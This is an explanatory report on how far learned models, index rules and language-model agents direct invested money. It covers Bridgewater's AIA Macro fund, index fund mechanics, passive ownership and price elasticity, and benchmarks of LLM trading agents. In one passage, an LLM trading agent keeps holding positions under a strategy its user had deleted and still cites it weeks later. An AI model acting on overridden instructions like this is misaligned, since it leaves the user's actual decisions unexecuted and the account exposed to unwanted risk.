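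Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund firm, manages about $102 billion. *AIA Labs*, a page about the firm's AI unit, describes Bridgewater's traditional method as an "expert system", in which computers apply cause-and-effect rules that people worked out. One strategy, AIA Macro, gets its rules from a learned model instead. It has more than $4.5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026), or roughly a twentieth of the firm's total.

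### How much money learned models direct

Nobody publishes a direct count of the money that hedge funds and trading firms manage with machine learning, and the available figures cover only some of the funds. In China, quantitative funds managed around 1.4 trillion yuan (about $200 billion at seven yuan to the dollar) in 2025, and nearly 30% of their strategies incorporated AI, according to Caixin Global (2025). Capital Fund Management (CFM) in Paris manages about $35 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment*. Jupiter Asset Management has $30 billion in systematic share portfolios, and Xantium, which plans to separate from the hedge fund firm Tudor in early 2027, manages $9 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*.

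The total depends heavily on what one assumes about these funds:

| Assumption | Money included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Count only money for which the manager's own documents show that a learned model generates the investment rules | AIA Macro | $4.5 billion |
| Also count Chinese strategies that incorporate AI | AIA Macro and 30% of Chinese quantitative assets | About $65 billion |
| Count all the systematic money | AIA Macro, all Chinese quantitative assets, CFM, Jupiter's systematic portfolios and Xantium | About $280 billion |

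The middle row rests on the assumptions that Chinese strategies with AI are as large on average as those without it, and that AI chooses their positions. The second assumption is weaker, because a strategy also counts as one that "incorporates AI" if a language model scores company news and a hand-written formula does the rest. The last row counts all systematic trading as machine learning, which would be badly wrong for Bridgewater.

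These totals leave out Two Sigma, D. E. Shaw and Renaissance Technologies, three large American firms known for quantitative trading, so none of them is a worldwide estimate. The worldwide amount is at least several billion dollars and could be hundreds of billions, but the evidence doesn't support a narrower range.

On Form ADV, American investment advisers tell the SEC what type of private funds they run and how large the funds are, but not whether a person or a model picks the positions. The sizes are reported as gross assets, which include borrowed money, and adding up all the filings could count the same dollar twice because master funds pool money from other funds. Hedge Funds List's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*, which republishes this information, shows $3.3 billion of gross assets for one such master fund, an AIA fund, in March 2026.

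Assets are an even worse measure for trading firms such as XTX Markets, Jane Street and Citadel Securities, which mostly trade their own capital and can trade very large volumes while holding little inventory.

### What the firms let their models decide

Public accounts give the most detail about language models that help with research. Man Numeric, the quantitative unit of the British fund manager Man Group, has a system called AlphaGPT that proposes trading signals, the forecasts or indicators a fund uses to build its positions. According to the newsletter AI Street, one component checks the proposals for statistical significance, risk and economic sense, and people review the work. A senior portfolio manager at Man Numeric says some of the signals have met the same standards as human research.

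AlphaGPT therefore supplies an input to decision 2, what to buy or sell, but people need to review its proposals. That review can have large consequences because a signal that a fund adopts may affect thousands of trades that nobody examines individually.

At Citadel, an American hedge fund firm, people keep more control of decision 2. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use* reports that some of the firm's investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that can do independent research. But Citadel encourages the teams that analyse companies to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, rather than have it come up with investment theses by itself. Morgan's *Tale of two halves* reports that Citadel's chief executive, Ken Griffin, has said AI agents finish in hours or days work that takes employees with PhDs weeks or months.

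The best recent account of Two Sigma concerns decision 5, the limits on a system and who can stop it. Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, describes a conference talk by John Feminella, a senior architect there who spoke in a personal capacity. The firm's approved software automatically registers each new agent with its owner, its purpose and the tools it can use, so a risk manager knows whom to call when an agent misbehaves. These details don't show which of Two Sigma's trading models learned their rules from data, or how much money those models control.

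The trading firms disclose less about their live models. Hedgeweek reports that XTX, Hudson River Trading and Optiver all have dedicated AI research operations. The Dutch regulator found that trading firms commonly feed learned forecasts directly into their quotes. If these three firms do the same, their models help determine the price of each trade and the size of the firm's position, and no person could approve the quotes one at a time. Renaissance and Jane Street reveal too little for an outsider to tell which decisions their models make.

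These accounts probably understate the role of machine learning in trading. Robinson explains that firms that used to avoid publicity now give talks because they compete with AI companies for researchers. A firm can impress recruits by describing its research assistant, but describing a profitable trading model would help its rivals.

### Bridgewater and the November 2026 report

The Financial Times reported on 13 November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Yet by then Bridgewater had been running a fund led by machine learning for more than two years.

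Basak (2024), in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, reported that Bridgewater's new fund would start trading on 1 July 2024 with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, and would use machine learning as the primary basis of its decisions. Bridgewater had tested the strategy since late 2023 with about $100 million from Pure Alpha, its main fund. In a risk disclosure, Bridgewater states that its "artificial investment associate" (AIA) generates the investment logic that the strategy implements. According to Institutional Investor (2026), people train the machine that determines the rules in AIA, while in the firm's other strategies AI helps people turn their own intuition into rules.

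People continue to do several tasks. When the fund started, Greg Jensen, the investment chief who runs it, told Basak that staff would help with risk management, data and trade execution. A September 2026 entry on Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* page still refers to "human-driven risk controls". McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a university commentary, describes dashboards that require a portfolio manager to approve any suggested trade.

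If that sign-off applies to AIA Macro, the two reports are consistent, because the model would choose the positions for $4.5 billion but couldn't trade any of it until a person accepted them. However, the commentary doesn't specify which Bridgewater fund uses the dashboards. Bridgewater's own disclosure suggests a looser arrangement, in which the firm uses AI tools "directly for investment and asset allocation decisions" once it has judged the use and the oversight acceptable. That could mean Bridgewater approves the system and its limits in advance and then lets it trade.

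The newspaper may also have been writing about a narrower kind of AI, since 凤凰网 presents the four firms' policies alongside survey results on AI agents. A bank or hedge fund could forbid an LLM agent to place orders while still using a learned model to forecast bond prices and set positions, as it has for years. The statement probably does not cover every learned model, because large banks also make markets, and software has to set many of their quotes faster than anyone could approve them.

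"On its own" most likely means "without human oversight". If so, Bridgewater can run a fund whose ideas come from a machine and still truthfully report that AI doesn't decide trades alone. The machine's authority depends on whether people approve each trade or only the system, and that isn't clear from Bridgewater's public documents.

### "Uses AI" and "AI selects positions"

In surveys, far more firms report using AI than giving it autonomy. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the surveyed firms had generative AI in production. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) describes a British survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 86% of firms had adopted AI but fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. About 100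 financial firms of many kinds responded to the British survey, so its results don't describe hedge funds in particular.

A trading firm can use AI for work that has little to do with trading. Citadel Securities, a market maker separate from the hedge fund firm Citadel, has a system that reads project reports, staff messages, meeting notes and code changes to predict which internal projects will run into trouble. Robinson reports a test on past records in which 18 of every 100 projects that the system flagged got into difficulty within three months, compared with 10 of every 100 that it didn't flag. A survey would rightly count this as AI in production at one of the world's largest trading firms, although the system doesn't choose shares or send orders.

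Surveys can also understate the use of machine learning. A fund that has used decision trees to rank shares since 2010 may answer "no" to a question about generative AI, even if it uses them to choose every position it holds.

### Performance

AIA Macro has made money, but it has returned less than Pure Alpha, the Bridgewater fund in which people write the rules. In 2025 AIA Macro returned 11.9%, while Pure Alpha returned 33% and the S&P 500 just under 17%, according to Hedgeweek. The gap was smaller in 2026, when AIA Macro had gained 16.4% by 29 September and Pure Alpha gained 18.4% in the first nine months.

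Differences in risk don't explain much of the 2025 gap. Institutional Investor lists the versions of the funds as "AIA Labs 15" and "Pure Alpha 18 Percent". If those numbers are targets for annual volatility in percent, Pure Alpha takes a fifth more risk. Raising AIA's 11.9% return by a fifth still gives only about 14%.

However, the comparison doesn't fully separate people from machines, because Jensen oversees both funds and Pure Alpha receives the AI unit's tools and insights. If those tools helped Pure Alpha's managers, machine learning also contributed to the 33%.

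The record is also too short to separate skill from luck. AIA Macro has returned 13.2% a year since late 2023. With a volatility of 15%, the average annual return over nearly three years has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If cash paid 4% a year over that period, the fund beat it by about 9 points a year, or one standard error. A fund with no skill would do at least that well about one time in six. At the same rate of profit, the fund would need a record of about eleven years for its lead over cash to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

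The fund's record probably looks slightly better than it should because it starts in late 2023, when Bridgewater began its $100 million test, before clients put in their $2 billion. Firms test many strategies with their own money and offer clients the ones that work, so funds that reach the market tend to have good early returns. Returns from strategies that failed their tests would not be public.

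Indices of AI hedge funds, which average the returns of many such funds, have the same problem on a larger scale. If five AI funds gain 12% a year and five lose 4%, their average return is 4%. But if the five losing funds close and the index provider calculates past returns only from funds that still exist, the index shows 12%. A provider can avoid this survivorship bias by keeping closed funds in the record, but reporting is voluntary, and a manager can wait for a good year before sending in any figures. If the provider then adds the fund's earlier returns, the index gets a flattering history that no investor could have followed in real time.

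An index of AI funds may miss the best funds as well as the worst. Renaissance's Medallion fund, for example, is closed to outside investors, so Renaissance has no need to advertise its returns through an index. An index also relies on someone's judgement of what counts as an AI fund, and the label is good for marketing.

Chinese quantitative funds have reported higher returns. Caixin cites figures from the data firm Simuwang, published in October 2025, that put the average return of large funds at 44.65% on strategies that only buy shares. Such strategies rise with the market, so the return must be compared with that of a Chinese share index to judge the models. Large funds are also often large because they did well, so their average may overstate the returns of quantitative funds in general. The average also combines strategies that use AI with the majority that don't.

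Caixin also reports that many of the strategies that do use AI bought the same stocks when Chinese semiconductor shares rallied in early 2025. A fund's return in such a rally depends partly on other funds buying after it, and the profit can vanish if the funds all try to sell at once.

### Whether AI helps newcomers or large firms

In late 2026, investors disagreed about whether AI makes it easier to start a quantitative fund. JPMorgan's fund management arm argued in its fourth-quarter hedge fund outlook that AI-assisted coding, cloud storage and rented computing power had lowered the barriers for new managers. A newcomer no longer needs a team of engineers to write a trading model or a data centre to run it. Griffin's remark about agents supports this view, since a founder with good agents might do research that used to require a whole department.

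Amadeo Alentorn, who runs Jupiter's systematic share portfolios, told Hedgeweek that newcomers still face high barriers because simple models were never the expensive part. His team has collected data live for 20 years, so when it tests a strategy on a day in 2012, it knows exactly which figures were available then. A newcomer who buys historical data may get figures that companies corrected later. Jupiter's records of its own trades, which no vendor sells, also help it predict what its next trade will cost. Small errors in these predictions matter a great deal, since costs determined whether the models that Rahimikia and colleagues tested made money.

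Staff are expensive too. Recruiters put first-year pay for people with a PhD in machine learning at $450,000 to $650,000, and sometimes $800,000. A new fund with $100 million that charges the traditional 2% a year earns $2 million in fixed fees, enough to pay three or four such people if it had no other costs. Qube Research & Technologies, an established quantitative firm, sponsors more than 70 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers.

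The disagreement is about whether AI can come up with good trading ideas or only carry them out. Chris Taylor, a partner at a quantitative trading firm in London, thinks agents are poor at generating ideas because their training data contain many examples of bad investment research and few, if any, of good research. Some of the signals AlphaGPT produced at Man Numeric passed the same tests as human ones, which is evidence against his view. But those tests used past data, and Taylor reports that features developed with AI often improve historical simulations enormously and add far less in live trading, even when researchers correct for the number of ideas they have tried.

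Cheap research can make that problem worse, because a team that tests more worthless rules will see more of them pass by luck. If agents let it test 100,000 such rules at the 5% level, about 5,000 will seem to work. A large firm can try the rules that pass with small amounts of real money and wait for results, as Bridgewater did with its $100 million. A newcomer with one strategy and impatient clients may not be able to do this.

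Good ideas from an AI model may not help a newcomer if its competitors can get them from the same model. Dan Morillo, a former head of quantitative share research at Citadel, argued in 2024 that AI supplies the consensus view, whereas funds profit by differing from it. One way for a fund to differ is to use proprietary data. Bridgewater reported in June 2026 that it could train models to beat leading general-purpose ones at filtering information for investors, at a fraction of the cost. It also reported similar results on database queries, which it attributed to data that experts had checked.

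Alentorn and Bridgewater both benefit if clients believe that only established firms can compete, while JPMorgan's fund arm may gain from interest in new managers. The largest expected launch supports Alentorn's side. Xantium's $9 billion would be a record for a new quantitative firm, ahead of the $8.4 billion Systematica had when it left BlueCrest in 2015, and both developed inside established hedge fund businesses. But a newcomer with a few agents and $20 million wouldn't appear in a ranking of the largest launches. If AI has lowered the barriers, the first signs would be small funds surviving for several years without a large firm's data or money.

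## Index funds as allocation by rule

An index fund allocates money by a rule much simpler than a learned model. It holds the securities of a published index in the index's proportions, so it doesn't need to forecast any company's returns. American index funds held $21.88 trillion in June 2026, according to *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), a monthly count by the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. By comparison, learned models may direct hundreds of billions of dollars in hedge funds.

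### From savings to shares

Most large share indices weight companies by market value, which is the price of a share times the number of shares. Suppose an index contains three companies and savers put $10 million into a fund that tracks it:

| Company | Market value | Weight in the index | Fund buys | Fraction of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 billion | 50% | $5 million | 0.001% |
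| B | $300 billion | 30% | $3 million | 0.001% |
| C | $200 billion | 20% | $2 million | 0.001% |

Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani (2026), in *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms*, write the rule as a formula:

H = A × M / M_B

Here H is the fund's holding in a company, A is the fund's total assets, M is the company's market value and M_B is the market value of the whole index. Dividing both sides by M shows that the fund owns the same fraction of every company, A / M_B.

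For this reason the fund needn't trade when prices change. If company A's price doubles, its weight in the index rises from 50% to 67%, but the value of the fund's holding in A doubles too, so the fund still matches the index. The fund has to trade when savers add or withdraw money, when companies issue or buy back shares, and when the index changes.

The $10 million can reach the market in two ways. In an index mutual fund, savers send cash, the fund issues new shares at that day's closing value, and its traders buy the three companies. In an exchange-traded fund (ETF), investors trade the fund's shares with one another on an exchange. If many savers want ETF shares, their price may rise above the value of the fund's holdings. A trading firm that has an agreement with the fund can then buy A, B and C in the right proportions, exchange them with the fund for new ETF shares, and sell those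 at a profit. When savers sell, the firm does the reverse, buying ETF shares cheaply and redeeming them for the companies' shares. With an ETF, the trading firm's software, rather than the fund's, may therefore choose when to make each purchase.

### When a company joins the index

Index providers usually count only a company's free float, the shares that the public can trade. Suppose company D, worth $250 billion, joins the index, but its founder keeps 60% of the shares. The index counts the other $100 billion, so its total rises to $1,100 billion and D gets a weight of 9.1%.

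If funds with $100 billion track this index, they have to buy about $9.1 billion of D. To pay for it, they sell about $4.5 billion of A, $2.7 billion of B and $1.8 billion of C. They end up with 9.1% of D's free float but only 3.6% of the whole company. Becker and colleagues find that differences in free float help explain why index investors own more of the typical company in some regions than in others.

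Providers normally announce such changes days in advance, and many funds wait to buy until the market closes on the day of the change, because the index uses that closing price. Anyone can work out what the funds will need and buy D first. *On the hidden costs of passive investing* (Tasitsiomi, 2025) estimates that waiting for the close costs hundreds of basis points more than buying gradually after the announcement. At 200 basis points, the funds in the example would overpay by about $180 million. Because D enters the index at the same inflated price, the funds would still match the index, and their reports wouldn't show the overpayment as an error.

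### How much index investors own

Index funds held 52% of the money in American long-term funds (all but money market funds) at the end of 2025, up from 19% in 2010, according to the Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book*. That figure includes bond funds and foreign stock funds. Among funds for American stocks, index funds held 63.8% of the money in June 2026.

Index funds for American shares held 19% of the value of the American stock market at the end of 2025, and actively managed funds held 11%. The remaining 69% or so belonged to others, such as individuals, pension funds, insurers and hedge funds. A headline that index funds "own more than half" is correct only if it refers to money in funds, not the whole market.

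But some of those other investors follow indices too. *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is* (Chinco and Sammon, 2024) estimated that passive investors of all kinds owned 33.5% of the American stock market in 2021, when index funds held 16%. The difference comes partly from institutions that run their own index portfolios, such as a large pension fund that buys shares in the 500 companies in an index itself. The estimate also covers "closet indexers", managers who charge for picking shares but hold nearly the same portfolio as an index.

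They inferred the total from the burst of trading on days when an index changes. Loualiche (2023), in a discussion of their study, reduces the method to one equation, in which the money tracking the index times the new company's weight equals the value of its shares traded. If investors traded $18.2 billion of company D's shares at the close, and D's weight was 9.1%, about $200 billion would have to be tracking the index. If known index funds held $100 billion, they would account for only half of that.

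This assumes that nearly all of the extra trading comes from investors who track the index. Klement, an investment commentator, objects that active investors also have good reason to trade then, because less liquid shares are easiest to buy and sell when many others are trading, and that the two groups can't be separated in the data. He was responding to an earlier draft, which put the share at 37.8% (Advisor Perspectives, *Passive Stock Investors Are Bigger Market Force Than Thought, Study Says*, 2022). Klement still thinks the true share is well above that of index funds alone. "About a third" is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2021, but it is more likely to be an overestimate than the 16% figure for index funds, which comes from funds' reported holdings.

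Becker and colleagues estimate that index investors held 16.9% of the world's stock market value at the end of 2023, up from 3.0% in early 2004. They classified investors by the pattern of their holdings, so they didn't need to know which index each one followed. The number of companies in which index investors owned at least a 10% stake rose from 232 in 2004 to about 5,300 at the end of 2023, half of them outside the United States.

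Index funds own a lot of stock but need to trade little of it. Price changes alone don't require a fund to buy or sell, so it can keep most of its shares for years. High-frequency firms, by contrast, trade a great deal and hold little overnight.

### Who makes the decisions

Savers decide how much to invest. Their employers often limit the choice of funds by selecting those in a pension plan, but savers can usually move their money elsewhere.

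The index provider decides what the fund holds and in what proportions. Some providers use little judgement. The Russell 1000, for example, includes roughly the thousand largest American companies. For the S&P 500, a committee chooses among eligible companies and can pass over one that is large enough. *Passive in Name Only* (Robertson 2018) criticises the habit of treating indices as if nobody had made them. In 2017 the providers of both indices announced new rules for companies that issue non-voting shares. Such a change can make funds buy or sell billions of dollars of shares without any fund manager changing their view of a company.

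The fund's sponsor, the company that sets up and runs it, picks the index. Assets have become more concentrated among the largest sponsors, partly because index funds have grown. The five largest managed 58% of American mutual fund and ETF assets at the end of 2025, up from 35% in 2005.

Index fund software has very little discretion. Once the provider has published the weights and the fund knows the day's inflow, there is only one correct purchase, which an outsider can check with a spreadsheet. A learned model investing a $10 million inflow might buy any of 3,000 companies, and its manager couldn't say beforehand which. Index software may send large orders without anyone approving each one, but it has no authority to favor one company over another. A learned model that controls a small account can therefore have more authority than the software that runs a trillion-dollar index fund.

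An index fund's software has some discretion over details. A fund that tracks thousands of companies may buy only a representative sample, and an execution algorithm may choose when to trade. Errors in these choices create a gap between the fund's return and the index's. If an index provider used a learned model to choose the index's members, that model, rather than the funds' software, would have authority over the holdings of every fund that tracked the index.

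### Voting the shares

Owning shares also brings votes at company meetings, and voting is not one of the five trading decisions. Savers own the fund, but the fund normally delegates its votes to the firm that manages it. In the year to June 2025, American funds of all kinds cast nearly 10.3 million votes on 26,106 proposals at the 3,000 largest public companies. They supported management's proposals 92% of the time and shareholders' proposals 25% of the time.

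The 92% partly reflects routine business, since 84% of management's proposals were uncontested elections of directors or approvals of auditors. Funds supported shareholder proposals for stronger shareholder rights or weaker takeover defences more often (48%) than social and environmental ones (15%). These figures combine index and active funds, so they can't show whether index managers defer to management more than active managers do.

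O'Donnell (2020), in *Index funds defer to corporate management*, reports research that found the funds tend to do so. The article also includes the argument that Vanguard, BlackRock, State Street and Fidelity could restrict companies' political spending simply by voting to restrict it. If both points are right, a few firms have great power over companies but seldom use it against management.

Whether this weakens the supervision of companies depends partly on which investors the index funds replaced. Gormley and Kim (2025), in *Do Index Funds Monitor?*, corrected an influential earlier study and found that when a company joins an index, index funds replace smaller institutional investors, while active funds own no less of the company than before. On that evidence, active funds still have as many votes.

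### How far active investors make up for passive ones

An active investor may buy more of a stock when its price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which an investor increases her holding when the price falls by 1%. An index fund's elasticity is roughly zero, because the fund keeps the same fraction of the company at any price. If many investors switch to index funds and the remaining investors don't change how they trade in response, a given purchase will move prices more.

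Other investors may respond by trading more aggressively, however, because they have more to gain when fewer rivals are hunting for mispriced shares. Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2024), in *How Competitive is the Stock Market?*, estimated the strength of this response from the portfolios of American institutional investors. Because an investor faces different rivals in each share, they could compare how she trades among aggressive rivals with how she trades among passive ones. They found that when the market's elasticity for a share falls by 1, an individual active investor raises hers by about 3, a number they call χ (chi).

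Suppose every investor starts with elasticity E₀, and then a fraction of them becomes passive, leaving a fraction α active. Each active investor's elasticity rises to E₀ + χ(E₀ − E), where E is the market's new elasticity. Since only the active investors contribute to it,

E = α[E₀ + χ(E₀ − E)]

and solving for E gives

E / E₀ = α(1 + χ) / (1 + αχ)

With α = 0.7 and χ = 3, the market keeps 90% of its original elasticity. If active investors didn't react at all (χ = 0), it would keep only 70%, and if they reacted without limit, it would keep 100%. Their reaction at χ = 3 therefore makes up for about two-thirds of the loss.

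In their full model, which allows for differences among investors and among shares, Haddad and colleagues find that the growth of passive investing over 20 years made demand for individual shares 11% less elastic. Chaudhry (2026), in a conference discussion of this field, gives a typical estimate that buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 2%. An 11% fall in elasticity would increase that price impact to about 2.25%. This change is noticeable, but far smaller than the collapse in price-setting that some critics of index funds fear.

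Sammon and Shim (2024), in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, traced who sold the shares that index funds bought over 20 years. On average, the main suppliers were the companies themselves, which can issue new shares when demand is strong.

### The inelastic markets hypothesis

When savers move money from an active share fund to an index fund, the prices of individual shares can change without changing the total value of the stock market. The total changes more easily when money comes from outside the stock market, such as from bonds. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) estimates that every $1 investors move from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. In standard theories the effect is close to zero, because investors sell as soon as prices rise above the value of future dividends.

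A simplified case shows how the multiplier could be so large. Suppose all shares belong to mixed funds that must keep 80% of their money in shares. They have $80 billion in shares and $20 billion in bonds and cash. Savers add $1.25 billion, so the funds want to buy another $1 billion of shares. But only other funds have shares to sell, so the cash moves from one fund to another. The funds now have $21.25 billion outside shares, and they meet the 80% rule only when their shares are worth four times that, or $85 billion. Share prices must therefore rise enough to add $5 billion to the value of the market, five times the extra demand.

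Gabaix and Koijen argue that real markets have too few investors who are free to sell, because many institutions keep a stable proportion of their money in shares and hedge funds hold less than 5% of the market. To estimate the multiplier, they used American data from 1993 to 2018, isolated changes in demand specific to particular groups of investors, and measured how the whole market's price responded.

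Their result depends on which groups are included. Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, repeated the estimate with a revised method. With all twelve groups, the multiplier was 5.05 for the original period and 4.46 for late 1988 to 2025, but both estimates failed a test of the method's assumptions. With six groups, the estimates passed, and the multipliers were 8.70 and 9.42. When they applied Gabaix and Koijen's method to those six groups, the multiplier for 1993–2018 was −7.13, which would mean that buying shares makes the market fall.

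*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) starts from how orders move prices during the trading day and predicts a multiplier of around one for a single company. The multiplier is higher if the company's share price is volatile and lower if investors trade a large part of its value each day. This supports the idea that demand moves prices. The multiplier for the whole market could well be higher than for a single company, since an investor can replace one share with another more easily than she can replace all shares with bonds.

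van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2025), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, make a more fundamental objection. Investors care about how long a price change will last. If a share is 5% too expensive and everyone expects the price to correct itself next week, selling it is very attractive. If the correction will take ten years, selling gains only about half a percentage point a year, and few will bother. A researcher who observes the second case and ignores the time involved may conclude that investors hardly react to prices at all. Van Binsbergen and colleagues find that common methods give elasticities that are wrong by orders of magnitude, or even have the wrong sign.

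Van der Beck (2022), in *On the Estimation of Demand-Based Asset Pricing Models*, studied changes in investors' portfolios instead of the portfolios themselves and found elasticities four times as large as earlier work had suggested. Investors also reacted more strongly over longer periods, so part of the price impact disappeared with time. If savers sold bonds to put $10 million into the three-company index fund, a multiplier of 5 would add $50 million to the value of the stock market. There is good evidence for some increase, but the $50 million could be several times too high, and part of it might not last.

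## Language models as traders and portfolio managers

Unlike index fund software, an LLM agent may choose almost everything it buys, because its whole instruction can be a sentence such as "make this account grow". Since 2023, researchers and companies have tested such agents on historical data, with simulated money in live markets, and with small amounts of real money. Most of these tests are too short to separate skill from luck, and the longest found no skill.

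### How an agent trades

A language model only reads and writes text. An ordinary program around it collects the data, turns the model's answers into orders and keeps the records. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *StockBench*, describe a typical cycle, which their agents go through once each trading day. With invented numbers, a day might go like this:

1. The program sends the model the opening prices and recent news for 20 companies, along with the account's holdings and its trades over the past week.
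2. The model picks a few companies to examine more closely and receives further data on them, such as market value and the ratio of price to earnings.
3. For each company, the model chooses to increase, reduce or keep the holding. It sets a target of $12,000 for a company whose shares cost $160 and which the account doesn't yet own.
4. The program converts the target into 75 shares and checks the account's cash. If there is only $9,000, it rejects the decision and requires a new one.
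5. The program buys the shares at the opening price and records the new holdings, which become part of the next day's input.

In a live system, the program would send the order to a broker or an exchange. The model decides what to buy and how much to hold (decisions 2 and 3), while people decide how much money it gets and which checks it must pass. Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes miscalculated the number of shares or answered in a format the program couldn't read, and the checks catch such mistakes. Models trained to reason at length made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more formatting ones.

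An LLM agent's weights usually stay fixed while it trades, so it isn't an adaptive model in the strict sense. But many agents can save notes for later, so an agent may act differently on Friday than on Monday without being refitted. Old notes can also mislead it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that held 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later.

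### From headlines to teams of agents

In 2023 the economists Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang ran the first well-known study. They asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, and found that its answers helped predict the next day's returns. ChatGPT did not act as an agent, because a fixed rule written by the researchers turned its forecasts into trades.

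Later systems let the model choose the trade. FinMem, from 2023, is a single agent with a layered memory that keeps annual reports longer than daily news. TradingAgents, from 2024, divides the work among several agents. Some write reports on company accounts, news, public mood and price patterns. Two others argue for and against buying, a trader proposes an order, and a risk team and a manager review it. The manager is also a language model, so requiring its approval doesn't limit the system's authority to trade the way requiring a person's approval would. If all the roles run on the same model, the reviewers may make the same mistakes as the trader.

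Early tests of these systems were small. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists FinMem as tested on five shares over six months, and TradingAgents on three shares over three months.

### When the model has already read the answer

Testing language models on historical data has a special problem called look-ahead contamination. A model learns from text that includes both old news and later articles about what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a loan to the photography company Kodak. A model trained after that date may have learned that the shares then rose sharply, so if a researcher shows it the headline and asks for a forecast, the correct answer may come from memory. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem when they asked GPT-5,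 with its search function off, about Apple's share price in 2021 and its "prediction" matched what had happened.

A model can spoil a test by remembering only a few outcomes. Suppose it has no skill and guesses right half the time, but remembers the outcome of one headline in 50. It will be right 51% of the time (2% from memory plus half of the other 98%). In Rahimikia and colleagues' tests, accuracy of about 51% was enough for a high Sharpe ratio before costs.

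Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date is unreliable, because nobody can check that it has done so. Researchers have three better remedies.

One way to avoid testing a model on events covered in its training data is to use only news from after the training cut-off, the date of the newest text in that data. Lopez-Lira and Tang did this, as did Chen and colleagues. But the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include news about the markets of spring 2025, so Chen and colleagues plan to keep replacing their test data.

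Another approach is to train a separate model for each year. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion word fragments written before its cut-off date. To check the cut-offs, the developers measured how well the models predicted text from different years. Predictions got steadily worse for text written after the cut-off, as expected if the models had never read it. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their results may not carry over to those.

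The third is to let the agent trade live, since the model can't have read about future prices. But a live test can't be repeated over the same weeks. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that language models can produce drastically different trades from one run to the next, even with settings meant to remove randomness, and concludes that a single live run is statistically unreliable.

### Twenty years of past data

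Li and colleagues built a test called FINSABER to check whether the published successes would hold up. They began by rerunning FinMem on four well-known shares over the period its developers had used, from October 2022 to April 2023:

| Share | Buying and holding | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
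| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% |

Every rerun did worse than the reported results, and even the reported results beat buying and holding by a wide margin only for Tesla and Amazon. GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version on three of the four shares.

They then extended the test to 2004–2024 and charged normal commissions. To avoid survivorship bias, they used fixed methods to choose shares from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later failed or left the stock market. For randomly chosen shares, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year. FinAgent, another LLM system, returned 4.5%, and FinMem lost 0.1%.

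FinAgent did better with shares that had recently risen. It returned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38. Since the returns and Sharpe ratios are averages over many shares and periods, a few very large gains probably account for the high return.

To separate skill from market exposure, Li and colleagues fitted a standard equation to the returns:

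R_s − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

R_s is the agent's return, R_m is the market's return and R_f is the interest on cash. β (beta) measures how strongly the agent's return moves with the market, and ε is the random remainder. α (alpha) is the return that market exposure doesn't explain. If the market beats cash by 10 points in a year, an agent with a beta of 0.76 should beat cash by 7.6 points without any skill.

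FinAgent had a beta of 0.76 and an alpha of 6.6% a year on the shares that had recently risen. A strategy with no skill would show an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time. FinMem's alpha was negative in both groups of shares with a published figure. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha in any group.

These poor results may be partly due to the age of the models, which date from 2024, and to the agents trading each share separately instead of managing a portfolio. Contamination can't explain them, because GPT-4o's training data probably covered many of the events and it still did badly.

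### Tests after the cut-off

In StockBench, 13 newer models each managed a whole portfolio, starting with $100,000 in simulated cash and trading 20 large American shares from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Buying equal amounts of all 20 shares and holding them returned 0.4%. The models' returns, each averaged over three runs, ranged from −2.8% to 2.5%. Chen and colleagues write in their summary that most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but in their results eight of the 13 had a higher return.

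That result is weaker than it looks, because the test charged no trading costs and returns varied between runs. An agent that traded 5% of its account each day at a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded would have lost about 0.4 percentage points of return over the 82 days, a fifth of the best model's lead. Kimi-K2, which came first when Chen and colleagues combined return and risk, returned 1.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across its three runs.

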